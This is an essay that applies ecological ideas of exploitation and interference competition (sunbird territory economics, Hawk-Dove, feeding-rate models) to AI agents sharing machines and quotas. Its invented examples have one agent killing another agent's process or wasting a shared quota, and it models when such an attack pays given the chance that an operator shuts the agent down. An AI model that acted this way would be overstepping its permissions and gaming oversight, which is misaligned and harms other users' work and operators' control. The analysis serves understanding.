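# Interference and exploitation competition from ecology, applied to conflict among AI agents

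## Two ways to compete: using up a resource and impeding a rival

In ecology, organisms compete when they harm one another because they need the same limited resource, such as food, water, light or space. Ecologists distinguish two main forms of competition. In exploitation competition, one organism harms another only by using up a resource that both need. In interference competition, one organism harms another by acting on it directly or restricting its access to the resource, for example by attacking it, poisoning it or shutting it out.

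The distinction comes from field and laboratory work on animals, but it also fits conflicts among AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web service. Agents often run side by side on the same machines and accounts, where one can leave too little of a shared resource for another or shut the other down. People who study AI agents have mostly described such conflicts without the ecological terms, and whether the terms would help is an open question. To be worth adopting, they should help people predict when agents will act against one another or choose a safeguard.

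### Exploitation and interference

Macmillan's textbook section *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* illustrates exploitation with desert rodents and ants, which eat the same seeds. When a mouse eats a seed, the ants can no longer eat it, even if they never meet the mouse. Macmillan's *Competition Is a Negative Interaction in which Species Overlap* illustrates interference with two species of desert ant. Workers of *Conomyrma bicolor* drop small stones down the nest entrance of a honeypot ant colony. The stones make it harder for the honeypot ants to get out to forage, but don't reduce the food outside.

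That last point is the core of the definition in *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, a paper on feeding rates. Exploitation reduces the quantity of the resource, while interference reduces access to a resource that is still present. The paper starts from the simplest formula for how fast one consumer feeds:

f = aR

Here f is the amount that one consumer eats per unit of time, R is the density of the resource, and a is the consumer's efficiency at turning possible encounters into meals. The number of consumers, C, does not appear in the formula, so neighbours can reduce what a consumer eats only by lowering R. If a is 0.1 and there are 100 prey items per square metre, each consumer eats 10 an hour; once the neighbours have eaten the prey down to 50, each gets 5. With interference, there are still 100 prey items, but each consumer gets only 5 an hour because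 it spends half its time dodging the others. Ecologists often write this by multiplying aR by C raised to a power m, where m is zero if there is no interference and negative if there is some. If m is −1, doubling the number of consumers halves what each one eats at the same prey density.

Interference can occur without aggression. Maurer (1984), in *Interference and Exploitation in Bird Communities*, distinguished active interference, in which birds behave so as to keep competitors from food, from passive interference, in which birds get in each other's way while foraging normally. For example, two birds whose paths cross may slow each other down. Some earlier researchers had seen few aggressive encounters between species and concluded that the birds competed by exploitation. Maurer objected that human observers can see or hear almost nothing of passive interference, so failing to notice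 it is little evidence that it is absent.

Experiments on shorebirds support Maurer. In *Interference Competition among Foraging Waders*, Vahl (2006) varied how food was distributed on the ground for captive ruddy turnstones. When the food lay in clumps, some birds could monopolise a clump, and the loss to the others could be unrelated to the amount of aggressive behaviour. *Intraspecific interference retards growth and development of cane toad tadpoles* lists four ways in which tadpoles may interfere with one another: aggression that restricts access to food, stress from repeated contact, the release of harmful chemicals or microbes, and a reaction to the mere sight of competitors.

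Exploitation is also hard to demonstrate. Many experiments have shown that birds reduce the number of insects and spiders around them, but Maurer pointed out that the reduction must be large enough to hurt the other species. In one experiment he cites, E. O. Minot removed the broods of blue tits from an English oak wood, and the great tit nestlings there grew heavier than those in a control area. Maurer took this as a sign that blue tits normally eat enough caterpillars to affect great tits. He is probably right, though with fewer chicks to feed, the blue tits may also have spent less time in the great tits' way.

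### Where the words came from

The vocabulary took more than a decade to settle. In 1954, Charles Elton and Richard Miller used "interference" for nearly any process by which one species lowers a competitor's breeding or raises its mortality. M. V. Brian, an entomologist who worked on ants, used both terms in the title of a 1956 paper, *Exploitation and interference in interspecies competition*. Later authors often credit Thomas Park as well. His two species of flour beetle, raised together in containers of flour, ate each other's eggs and pupae, a harm separate from any shortage of flour. By the time Maurer wrote, the usual reference for the two terms was a 1967 review by Miller.

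Birch (1957), in *The Meanings of Competition*, found four meanings of "competition" in use, the broadest of which was nearly a synonym for natural selection. One intermediate meaning covered any interference of one species with another, whether or not they used the same resources. Birch wanted to keep only the strictest meaning, in which animals compete when they use a common resource that is in short supply, or when they harm one another while seeking a resource that is not in short supply. These two cases correspond fairly well to exploitation and interference as ecologists now use the words, although interference can also occur when the resource is scarce.

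Birch also held that competition can change the size of another species' population only when some resource is short, except in special cases of threat. So an animal may well suffer from interference when resources are plentiful, but in his view this would seldom shrink its population.

### Scramble and contest

The Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson introduced the terms scramble and contest competition, which are often confused with exploitation and interference. The usual reference is his *An outline of the dynamics of animal populations* (1954). The terms describe how a resource ends up divided. In a pure scramble all individuals get equal shares, while in a pure contest some win what they need and the others lose.

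Suppose there are ten units of food and each animal needs two to survive. In a scramble, the animals split the food equally. In a contest, the winners each take the two units they need and the losers get nothing. Five animals all survive under either kind of competition. With six, a scramble gives each animal 1.67 units and all of them die, while a contest leaves five alive. The outcomes are the same with a hundred animals: none survive a scramble and five survive a contest. This difference is why the distinction matters so much to ecologists who model populations.

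Real cases seldom reach either extreme. *Scramble and Contest Competition* (2021), a chapter on population models, plots the number of offspring against the number of parents and finds that the two types form a continuum, with elements of both in every curve. *The effects of asymmetric competition on the life history of Trinidadian guppies* criticises the classical version of contest for treating all individuals as identical, so that winning does not depend on size, strength or any other trait.

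Many authors use "contest" as a synonym for interference competition and "scramble" as a synonym for exploitation competition. *Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition*, a feeding study on monkeys, introduces the terms this way. This usage makes sense because an animal that fights for food usually tries to get more than an equal share. But the way animals compete doesn't always determine how the food is divided. In the monkey study, individuals of very different rank got equivalent amounts of food under mixed feeding conditions, although high-ranking monkeys can normally push others aside. A division can also be unequal without interference, as when one party books the last table in a restaurant and the next gets none. It is therefore safer to use "exploitation" and "interference" for how the harm arises, and "scramble" and "contest" for how the resource is divided.

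### Schoener's six mechanisms

In 1983 the ecologist Thomas Schoener reviewed field experiments on competition between species and replaced the two categories with six more concrete ones.

| Mechanism | What the competitor does | Example | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumptive | Eats or absorbs the resource | Rodents eat seeds that ants also need | Exploitation |
| Preemptive | Occupies a space, and keeps others out simply by being there | A barnacle settles on bare rock | Disputed |
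| Overgrowth | Grows over or upon another organism | A coral spreads across its neighbour | Mostly interference |
| Chemical | Releases a substance that harms others | A plant gives off a toxin into the soil | Interference |
| Territorial | Defends a space by aggression | A warbler drives another species off its patch | Interference |
| Encounter | Harms others on meeting them while moving about | A gull robs another bird of its fish | Interference |

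Preemption is the hardest of the six to classify. A bird that moves into a nest hole is using a resource, which suggests exploitation. But the hole still exists, and the bird's body blocks the way in, which suggests interference. Maurer classified preemption as interference. Other accounts of Schoener's scheme group it with consumption, on the grounds that space is a resource like any other.

Overgrowth is similarly hard to classify. A plant that climbs over its neighbour consumes the light, but it may also smother the neighbour or break its stems. Definitions differ even on territorial defence, which seems the clearest case of interference. *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* counts a resource as reduced when others "consume or control it", which would include a defended territory. The Macmillan textbook, by contrast, uses the defence of a resource to define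 interference.

One case falls between the two categories. When a bird hunts, its prey may hide, and for a while other predators can't catch them. Eric Charnov and colleagues described this in 1976. Maurer treats it as passive interference because the bird, though only looking for food, has reduced the prey available to others without using them up.

### Two tests for any case

A list of mechanisms is of limited use outside biology, because software has no toxins and does not grow over its neighbours. Two questions that follow from the ecologists' definitions still apply, though the ecologists did not put them in this form.

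The plenty test is whether the harm would stop if the resource became plentiful. It follows from Birch's two-part definition, only one part of which requires a shortage. The consumption test is whether the harm would occur if the rival did nothing except consume. It follows from the idea that exploitation does harm only by using up the resource.

The rodents harm the ants only by eating seeds, and more seeds would end the harm. *Conomyrma* harms its rivals by putting stones in their nest entrance. Ten times as much food outside would not help ants that cannot get out, and *Conomyrma* could have eaten the same food without using stones.

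The two tests give different results for a territory. The harm would not occur if the owner only ate, so the consumption test points to interference. But plenty may well end the harm too, because the owner may stop defending once food is so abundant that defence is no longer worthwhile. (Ecologists call the condition in which defence is worthwhile economic defendability.) It therefore makes sense to classify cases by the consumption test and use the plenty test to judge whether a larger supply would solve the problem.

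By this rule, competition for nest holes counts as exploitation, contrary to Maurer. A bird that occupies a hole is only using it, and more holes would end the shortage. The case of the hidden prey is still hard to classify. It is exploitation under the consumption test, even though the prey are still there, but most ecologists would call it passive interference. Computer systems present a similar problem with congestion, the loss of service that occurs when combined demand exceeds what a shared system can handle at once.

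### AI agents and what they share

An AI agent works in a loop. A model receives a text containing the task and a list of available tools, and it produces a command. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

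An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do. With a command line, it can read, change and delete files, install software, and start processes (running programs). If its account has sufficient permissions, it can also stop someone else's processes. Through web services, it can search, send messages, buy things, and make or cancel bookings.

Agents on the same machine share its processor time and memory. Agents on the same account often share a rate limit, which is a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time. Unlike a stock of seeds, this allowance refills by itself every minute or hour. Only one customer can book a given table or appointment. Agents can also harm each other through a shared resource that isn't scarce. Any number of agents can read the same file without using it up, but if two of them edit it, one may overwrite the other's work.

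*Resource competition and technological diversity* applies the distinction between interference and exploitation to firms and technologies, and proposes that the nature of the resource often determines how they compete. Competitors will fight over an indivisible resource, but they may share a divisible one and compete by exploitation. Agents would then fight over bookings and compete for quotas by using them up. Vahl found that divisibility affected how much his turnstones suffered from interference. As a rule for agents, though, it looks too simple, because an agent can lose an indivisible booking without a fight, merely by asking a second too late.

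Vahl notes that a definition of competition does not specify what counts as harm, so one must first choose something to measure. In evolutionary terms this should be fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, but Vahl measured how fast the birds ate because fitness is slow and difficult to observe. Agents do not breed, and natural selection does not act on the ending of a process. The usual measures for agents are whether an agent completes its task, how long it takes and what it costs, or how much profit it makes if the task is to sell something. One agent harms another, in this sense, if it makes the other do worse on such a measure.

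Natural selection can explain why an animal defends its food, because its ancestors left more offspring by doing so. For an agent, the explanation has to come from its training, its instructions and the tools available to it. Fighting also uses a bird's energy and sometimes injures it, whereas an agent with the right permissions can stop a process with a single short command.

Two invented examples show how the tests work. In the first, two agents share an account that allows 1,000 requests an hour. One is indexing a large archive and sends 950 requests in the first ten minutes. The other needs 200 requests to finish a report, gets 50, and then receives only error messages. If the limit were 5,000, both would finish. The indexing agent only used the service for its own task. This is exploitation competition, and it still would be if the indexing agent had known about the report.

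In the second example, two agents run long calculations on the same machine. One finds that its calculation is slow, lists the running processes, sees that the other agent's process is taking up most of the memory, and stops it. The other agent loses six hours of work. This is interference competition, because merely using the machine would not have caused that loss. The plenty test is harder to apply here. With more memory, the first agent might have had no reason to stop anything. But extra memory would not have protected the other agent's work if the first agent had stopped it anyway, for instance because it mistook the process for a leftover from an earlier job.

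A small change to either example can move it to the other class. Suppose the agent in the second example never stops anything itself, but its calculation fills the memory and the operating system shuts down the largest process, which happens to belong to the other agent. The same six hours are lost, but this is exploitation because the cause is consumption. Or suppose the agent in the first example has finished its index and keeps sending pointless requests so that the other agent cannot get through. This is interference, but the service's log might show the same 950 requests in the same ten minutes, so an investigator would have to know what the requests were for to tell the two cases apart.

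## Sunbirds and the cost of defending food: when interference pays

An animal can't eat while it is chasing a rival away from its food, which is one reason many animals that need the same food never fight over it. In 1964 the biologist Jerram Brown proposed in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* that natural selection should favour aggression over a resource only if the individual gains more by defending it than it loses in time, energy, missed opportunities and injuries. Brown called a resource that meets this condition economically defendable.

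Two of Brown's examples show how the condition can fail. Brandt's cormorant nests on coastal cliffs and islands but fishes at sea, where no bird could keep others off a feeding ground. It defends only its nest and a few feet of rock, however scarce the fish are. A male sage grouse could guard a feeding area, but a long field study had found enough food for all the grouse during the breeding season. Guarding it would waste effort, so Brown classed this food as "physically but not economically defendable". The males instead fight over small display grounds where females come to choose a mate.

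Brown counted gains and losses to the individual bird and ignored those to the population. Defending a territory can therefore benefit its owner even if the birds kept out never breed.

### The sunbird calculation

Brown gave no numbers for his rule, but Frank Gill and Larry Wolf supplied some in 1975 by studying golden-winged sunbirds, which weigh about 15 grams and feed on nectar in the Kenyan highlands. In an interview with Hari Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, Gill recalled that their grant proposal was a general one about measuring costs and benefits, and that Brown's papers had been "seminal". Sunbirds suited this work because they store so little energy that a day without food can kill them. A bird's daily energy balance is therefore a reasonable stand-in for its chances of survival.

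College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces the figures. A sunbird uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour when sitting, 1.0 when foraging and 3.0 when chasing intruders. It needs about 13 kilocalories a day, including the night, and is active for about ten hours. A microlitre of nectar provides 0.7 calories, and emptying a flower takes 1.5 seconds. If the average flower holds V microlitres, the time a bird must spend foraging is

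hours of foraging = 7.74 / V

At one microlitre per flower, the bird has to make about 18,600 flower visits, which take up most of its day. At two microlitres it needs half as many.

Defence helps because nectar builds up in flowers when other birds can't reach them. If it raises the average from two microlitres per flower to three, daily foraging time falls from 3.87 hours to 2.58, and the bird can spend the other 1.29 hours sitting. Each hour of sitting instead of foraging saves 0.6 kilocalories, so the bird saves a little under 0.8 kilocalories in total. Each hour of chasing instead of sitting burns an extra 2.6 kilocalories. Dividing the total saving by 2.6 gives 0.3 hours, so defence saves energy overall as long as it takes less than about 18 minutes a day.

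The same steps give a general formula, where u is the nectar in an undefended flower and d the nectar in a defended one:

break-even minutes of defence ≈ 107 × (1/u − 1/d)

In each row of this table, defence raises the nectar per flower by half. The rows that start from two and four microlitres are worked examples from the lecture notes, and the others are calculated with the formula.

| Undefended flower (µl) | Defended flower (µl) | Foraging time saved (hours) | Break-even defence time (minutes) |
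|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.58 | 36 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.29 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.43 | 6 |

Gill and Wolf found that a sunbird spent about 17 minutes a day defending a typical territory, close to the model's break-even point of 18 minutes. That closeness, which College of the Holy Cross counts as support for the model, is weaker evidence than it looks. The model only requires defence to take less time than the break-even point, and a bird within a minute of it would gain almost nothing. The figure of 18 also depends on how energy use is counted. If the whole 3.0 kilocalories an hour is attributed to defence, without subtracting what the bird would have used by sitting, the break-even point drops to 16 minutes and the birds were defending slightly too long. Gill and Wolf also estimated energy use from a related species and an equation for other birds in flight, rather than measuring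 it directly. They acknowledged that the defended flowers might simply have been better ones.

A better test is whether the birds stop defending flowers when the extra nectar no longer makes up for the effort. In *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), Gill and Wolf compared two seasons. The summer of 1973 was dry, flowers were scarce, and some males defended theirs vigorously. In 1975 there were more rain and more flowers, and the birds mostly left the flowers undefended. They got 2.7 microlitres of nectar per flower that year without defence. According to the model, defended flowers would have had to yield 4.0 microlitres to make up for defence that took 2% of the day, or 5.5 if it took 3%. Even with no competitors, the flowers would have yielded only 4.4.

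Defending for the usual 17 minutes, just under 3% of a ten-hour day, would have been a loss. At 2% it might barely have been worthwhile. A few birds did defend on days when the yield of undefended flowers dropped to 1.0 to 1.5 microlitres. The two seasons also differed in other ways, such as the supply of insects, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the birds changed their behaviour in the direction the model predicts.

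Gill and Wolf also measured how much nectar loss defence prevents. They marked flower heads, recorded every visitor for four hours in the morning, and estimated how much nectar each one took. Territorial males lost 8% of the nectar to other birds, while males without territories lost at least 36%. To make up for these losses, a territorial male had to forage 17% longer and a male without a territory 72% longer. The other birds only drank the nectar, which is exploitation, so the territory owners were using interference to protect themselves from it.

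### Too little food and too much

Because foraging time is inversely proportional to nectar, losing the same amount of nectar adds far more foraging time when food is scarce. A drop from two microlitres per flower to one adds almost four hours, while a drop from six to five adds about 15 minutes. If undefended flowers hold six microlitres each, even unlimited nectar in the defended ones would make up for only about 18 minutes of chasing. Rich flowers may also attract so many intruders that keeping them away takes much longer than that. Defence is therefore worthwhile only below some level of nectar abundance.

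The formula makes defence more rewarding the scarcer the nectar, so it can't explain why defence stops being worthwhile when nectar is very scarce. Below about 0.8 microlitres per flower, a sunbird couldn't meet its needs in ten hours even if it had the flowers to itself. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* adds that when food is thinly spread, an animal may need an area too large to patrol. Similarly, the lowest yields Gill and Wolf recorded on territories, under two microlitres per flower, came just before the owners gave the territories up.

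Together the two limits imply that animals should defend food of intermediate abundance. Individuals differ in size, strength and need, so across a population aggression should gradually rise and then fall as food increases.

In most studies of other nectar-feeding birds, food supply affects whether the birds defend territories, though the details differ. Carpenter and MacMillen (1975), in *Threshold model of feeding territoriality*, compared the energy in the nectar available to Hawaiian honeycreepers with the birds' daily needs. Their model correctly separated the birds that held territories from those that didn't. Flower productivity mattered more than the number of intruders or how the flowers were distributed.

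*Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality* (Kodric-Brown and Brown, 1978) studied rufous hummingbirds that stop in Arizona on migration. The birds' territories varied a hundredfold in area but only fivefold in number of flowers. The birds seem to have defended about as many flowers as they needed, whatever area those flowers covered.

Other results fit less well. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) called the findings on territory size, food and intruders in nectar-feeding birds seemingly inconsistent. When flowers became sparser, rufous hummingbirds enlarged their territories but spent no more time defending them, although one would expect a larger area to take more guarding. In two species of reef fish, territories shrank when researchers added competitors and stayed the same when the food supply changed. That is nearly the reverse of the honeycreeper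 result, so food supply may not always matter more than the number of rivals.

### Clumps, timing and crowds

In a 1993 review, *Whether or not to defend?*, the biologist James Grant asked how the distribution of a resource, as well as its amount, affects its defence. In *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food*, Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre (2001) restate the predictions, list the evidence and add an experiment on Zenaida doves.

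| Feature of the resource | Aggression should be greatest when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Food is neither very scarce nor very plentiful | Nectar-feeding birds |
| Clumping in space | Food lies close together | White wagtails, brown hares, convict cichlids |
| Clumping in time | Items arrive one by one, not all at once | Zebrafish, Japanese medaka |
| Predictability in space | Food keeps appearing in the same place | Convict cichlids |
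| Predictability in time | Food appears at regular times | Zenaida doves, if the food is also clumped |
| Competitor density | There is an intermediate number of rivals | Zenaida doves, in part |

One animal can guard a small pile of seed but not a field. If ten items arrive together, rivals take some while the strongest animal is busy with one, but if they arrive one at a time, it may get them all. Predictability matters because winning a place is worth more if food will appear there again.

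The dove experiment took place at a harbour in Barbados, where grain spills during loading and the doves gather in flocks of up to 120 with little fighting. Nine kilometres away, doves of the same species defend territories all year. At six sites in the harbour, the researchers put out 40 millilitres of seed, either in a patch 8 centimetres square or over an area 6 metres square. During some periods they put it out at two o'clock every afternoon, and during others at irregular hours and not every day.

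Aggression was highest when the seed was both clumped and predictable. Neither clumping nor regular timing significantly affected aggression without the other. So one can't simply add up Grant's factors, because a resource that scores well on one may still not be worth fighting over. Individual doves may have become more aggressive as they learned the schedule, or aggressive doves may have been drawn to the predictable patches. The researchers could not tell which, because they hadn't marked the harbour birds.

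With clumped seed, aggression per bird rose until about five doves were feeding close together, and then fell. This fits Grant's prediction, since a dove can keep a few rivals off a pile but not many. Kaspersson, Sundström and colleagues (2013), in *Modes of Competition*, suggest a similar shift from defence to exploitation among young trout at high density. But with more than twelve doves, aggression rose again, which no theory had predicted. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that these doves had given up defending the whole pile and were fighting over their places at it.

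### When rivals can fight back

The sunbird calculation assumes that a certain amount of chasing keeps rivals away, whatever they might prefer. But the best choice for one animal often depends on what the others do, and game theory studies such choices. Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, found that game-theoretic models and simple cost-benefit models disagree about how aggression should change with food and with the number of competitors.

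The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s. Two animals of the same species meet over a prize worth V. An animal playing Hawk fights until it wins the prize or is injured and loses C. One playing Dove threatens but retreats unhurt if the other attacks.

- If two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, for an average of (V − C)/2.
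- If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing.
- If two Doves meet, each gets V/2 on average.

Let p be the share of Hawks in the population. The average payoffs are then

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (V − pC)/2. If V is larger than C, this is positive for every value of p, so Hawks always do better and everyone ends up fighting. If V is smaller than C, Hawks do better only while p is below V/C. Above that share, Hawks meet each other so often that Doves do better, so the population settles where the share of Hawks is V/C. For example, if the prize is worth 2 and an injured animal loses 10, one animal in five is a Hawk.

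Fighting can be stable even though it leaves everyone worse off. With a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 4, all the animals play Hawk and average 3 each. They would average 5 if they all played Dove, but a single animal that switched to Dove would get nothing.

According to *Punish the thief*, a study of how ownership evolves, the payoff from theft depends on how likely the owner is to attack and how costly the fight would be. The Hawk-Dove payoffs can illustrate this. If the owner attacks with probability q and the thief then fights back, the thief gains on average only if q is less than 2V/(V + C), where V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of injury. If V is 2 and C is 10, the threshold is one third, so a thief would lose on average against owners who attack half the time.

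### An invented example: two agents and one quota

Suppose two AI agents share an account that allows 60 requests a minute, and each has a job that needs 3,600 requests. If they split the quota equally, each sends 30 requests a minute and finishes in 120 minutes. An agent with the whole quota would finish in 60 minutes.

Now suppose one agent can stop the other at the start, and that this takes *a* minutes, during which the attacker sends no requests. The attacker then finishes after 60 + *a* minutes. If nothing can go wrong, attacking shortens the attacker's job whenever the attack takes less than an hour, and stopping a process may take a second.

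Something can go wrong, however. Let q be the chance that the attacker loses its own run, for instance because a person notices and shuts it down. In that case it finishes L minutes later than if it had left the other agent alone. On average, the attack saves time if

q < (60 − a) / (60 − a + L)

If the attack takes one minute and losing the run would set the agent back an hour, the attack is worthwhile when the risk of losing the run is below about 50%. If nobody would restart the run until the next morning, ten hours later, the risk has to be below 9%. The attack also becomes less worthwhile the longer the agent waits. After 90 minutes of sharing, each agent has 900 requests left, and the attack can save at most 15 minutes. With the same ten-hour delay, the risk would then have to be below about 2%.

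As with the sunbirds, a smaller quota makes the attack more rewarding, and the quota can be too small for an attack to help only when time is short. Suppose the jobs must finish within 90 minutes. Both agents meet the deadline if the quota is at least 80 requests a minute, and neither could meet it even alone if the quota is below 40. Stopping the other agent can determine whether an agent finishes on time only when the quota is between those figures.

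A third agent would change the incentives. With three equal shares, each job takes 180 minutes, and stopping one agent cuts that to 120 for the other two. The bystander saves the same hour as the attacker without taking any risk. Each agent may therefore do best to let another attack, and the same problem arises among bacteria that poison their competitors.

The two-agent case differs from Hawk-Dove because a peaceful agent loses its run if the other stops it, whereas a Dove retreats unhurt. If each agent can stop the other and only the faster one succeeds, striking first is the better choice whatever the other does, and a heavier loss for the loser strengthens the reason to strike. An agent that has been stopped can't retaliate, so restraint has to come from someone else, such as an operator who shuts down attackers.

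This arithmetic shows only when an attack would save time, and an agent may not try one even then. With that caveat, the animal studies and the example suggest that interference is more likely under five conditions:

1. **Defendable resource:** the attacker can keep rivals away from the resource and use what this frees.
2. **Intermediate scarcity:** there is enough for some competitors but not for all.
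3. **Competitor density:** there are enough rivals to cause a shortage, but few enough to keep away.
4. **Cheap attack:** stopping a rival costs little compared with the gain.
5. **Weak retaliation:** neither the rival nor anyone else is likely to make the attacker pay heavily.

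## Protozoa and trout: does crowding increase interference?

Crowding can increase or decrease interference. Animals in a dense population get in each other's way more often, but an animal with too many rivals may give up trying to keep them off its food. Experimenters have difficulty finding out which effect is stronger, because crowding also leaves less food for each animal, and they can easily mistake that shortage for interference.

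### Interference in the feeding formula

Ecologists call the relation between the food available and the amount each consumer eats the functional response. The simplest version, f = aR, has no upper limit: if the food density R doubles, the consumer eats twice as much. Real animals also need time to subdue and eat what they find. If each item takes h hours to handle, the formula becomes

f = aR / (1 + ahR)

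If a is 0.1 and R is 100, a consumer that only searched would find ten items an hour. When each item takes six minutes to handle, it eats five an hour. With ten times as much food it eats 9.1, and it can never eat more than ten.

Interference brings in the number of consumers, C. The Hassell–Varley form multiplies a by C raised to the power m, which is zero without interference and negative with it:

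f = aRCᵐ / (1 + ahRCᵐ)

The Beddington–DeAngelis form, which two groups published independently in 1975, instead adds the time that consumers lose to one another:

f = aR / (1 + ahR + w(C − 1))

Here w measures how much time a consumer loses to each rival. When C is a count of animals, the formula uses C − 1 because, as Stouffer and Novak (2021), in *Hidden layers of density dependence in consumer feeding rates*, point out, an animal can't interfere with itself. In this form, rivals disturb only animals that are searching. In a third form, named after Crowley and Martin, they also disturb animals that are handling food:

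f = aR / ((1 + ahR)(1 + w(C − 1)))

The table continues the example with four consumers, and shows how many items each one eats in an hour.

| Form | Food density 100 | Food density 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Hassell–Varley, m = −0.7 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Beddington–DeAngelis, w = 0.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| Crowley–Martin, w = 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

In the Hassell–Varley and Beddington–DeAngelis forms, plentiful food removes most of the harm from interference, because the animals spend most of their time handling food and little time searching. In the Crowley–Martin form, each animal eats 60% less than it would alone, however much food there is. So whether interference still greatly reduces feeding when food is plentiful depends on whether rivals disturb each other only while searching or also while handling food.

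Stouffer and Novak fitted these forms to 77 sets of feeding data, along with a more flexible formula that includes Beddington–DeAngelis and Crowley–Martin as special cases. The flexible formula fitted best in 42 data sets and tied for best in another 24. Some data sets resembled one special case, some the other, and 28 matched neither. There seems to be no general rule about how far extra food relieves interference.

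Crowding may increase interference among ladybirds. In *Does Mutual Interference Affect the Feeding Rate of Aphidophagous Coccinellids?*, up to four ladybirds fed together on black bean aphids. When aphids were plentiful, the number of ladybirds made no statistically significant difference to how much each one ate. But the estimated time per aphid rose from 0.22 hours for a lone ladybird to about 0.34 hours in a group of four. If those estimates are right, crowding lowered the maximum feeding rate by about a third, so the non-significant result is only weak evidence that crowding did no harm.

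### How strong interference usually is

*Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* compiles 51 estimates of m from 37 studies. The earliest method of estimating m assumed that feeding increases linearly with food. Because feeding actually levels off, this method underestimated interference. The 35 estimates made with methods that avoid this bias had a median of −0.7 and a mean of −0.8.

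An exponent of 0 means that only the amount of food matters, as in pure exploitation. An exponent of −1 means that only the amount of food per consumer matters, so if the food and the consumers both double, each consumer eats the same as before. At −0.7, doubling the number of consumers cuts the rate at which each finds food by 38%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 80%. Only one of the 35 estimates was statistically indistinguishable from 0, while nine were indistinguishable from −1.

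Three estimates were close to −2, which means that doubling the number of consumers cuts each one's rate of finding food to a quarter. Two came from one study of parasitic wasps and the third from wolves hunting moose on Isle Royale in Lake Superior. Interference may be this strong because encounters between consumers increase with the square of their number. The wolf study was one of very few done in the wild, so the median mostly describes animals in laboratory containers.

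An exponent of −1 would also be expected if the animals simply shared a fixed amount of food, so it is easy to confuse interference with exploitation, as an experiment on stink bugs shows. In *Functional Response and Predation Potential of Arma custos (Fabricius) Against Tuta absoluta*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put one to five predatory stink bugs in a small container with 40 caterpillars for a day. The more bugs there were, the less each one ate. The Hassell–Varley form fitted the decline best, with an exponent of −0.725, almost exactly the median in the compilation.

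Jiang and colleagues warn that the design can't separate the effect of interference from the effect of having fewer caterpillars per bug. But they also measured how single bugs feed at different caterpillar densities, which allows a rough check. The last column of the table shows what each bug would eat, based on those measurements, if the bugs depleted the same 40 caterpillars but didn't interfere with each other.

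| Bugs in the container | Eaten per bug, observed | Hassell–Varley fit | Beddington–DeAngelis fit | Depletion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 |

The bugs ate less than we would expect from food depletion alone, so they probably did interfere with one another. Jiang and colleagues photographed starved females eating each other. But fitting the Hassell–Varley form to the last column gives an exponent of about −0.5, even though those figures include no interference. An exponent from an experiment like this one is weak evidence about interference unless the researchers allow for the food that the animals use up. One of the two methods behind the compilation's 35 estimates makes this allowance.

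### Protozoa in test tubes

Even with a constant exponent, each consumer finds less food as the population grows. The compilation left open whether the exponent also changes with density. Three of the older data sets it discusses showed hints that interference fades when consumers are few, but most did not.

In *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density affects population*, Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst (2016) tested whether crowding increases interference in *Colpidium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. They took it from the water-filled leaves of pitcher plants in Florida and grew it in tubes holding 30 millilitres of water and bacteria. Each tube received either 3 or 12 milligrams of dried bloodworms as food for the bacteria and started with about 0, 26, 77, 132 or 263 *Colpidium* cells per millilitre. They set up ten tubes for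 each combination of food and density, and 77 of the 100 remained after they discarded contaminated ones.

After 72 hours they counted the cells again and calculated how fast each population had grown. Growth per cell was slower in denser populations and faster with more food. Extra food helped most in the sparse populations and made little difference in the dense ones, even though competition was fiercest there.

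The researchers did not watch the cells feed. They worked backwards from growth, using a standard predator-prey model:

growth of the population = C(ef − μ)

Here e is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into offspring, μ is the death rate, and f is the Hassell–Varley feeding rate. Holdridge and colleagues fixed e at 0.8 and μ at 0.1 and looked for the values of a, h and m that best reproduced the measured growth. The exponent m averaged −0.24 at low density and −1.03 at high density. Starting density explained about 28% of the variation in m, and adding the food level did not improve the fit. They concluded that competition shifts from exploitation to interference as the population becomes denser.

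The proposed interference is mostly passive. Cells bump into each other while searching. They also form mats on surfaces where bacteria gather, and these mats may block other cells. Collisions and mats should both become more common with crowding.

Exploitation could also produce much the same pattern. If the cells share a fixed stock of bacteria, then with ten times as many cells, each gets a tenth of any extra food the experimenters add, so extra food does less for each cell's growth in a dense population. Holdridge and colleagues argue that 72 hours was too short for the bacteria to run low, since another laboratory found serious depletion in *Colpidium* cultures only after about 192 hours. But the time to depletion must depend on how many cells a culture starts with, and the team did not count the bacteria. They assumed that four times as much bloodworm meant four times as many bacteria,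 although the mix of bacterial species also changed with the food level, and some species may have been harder to eat.

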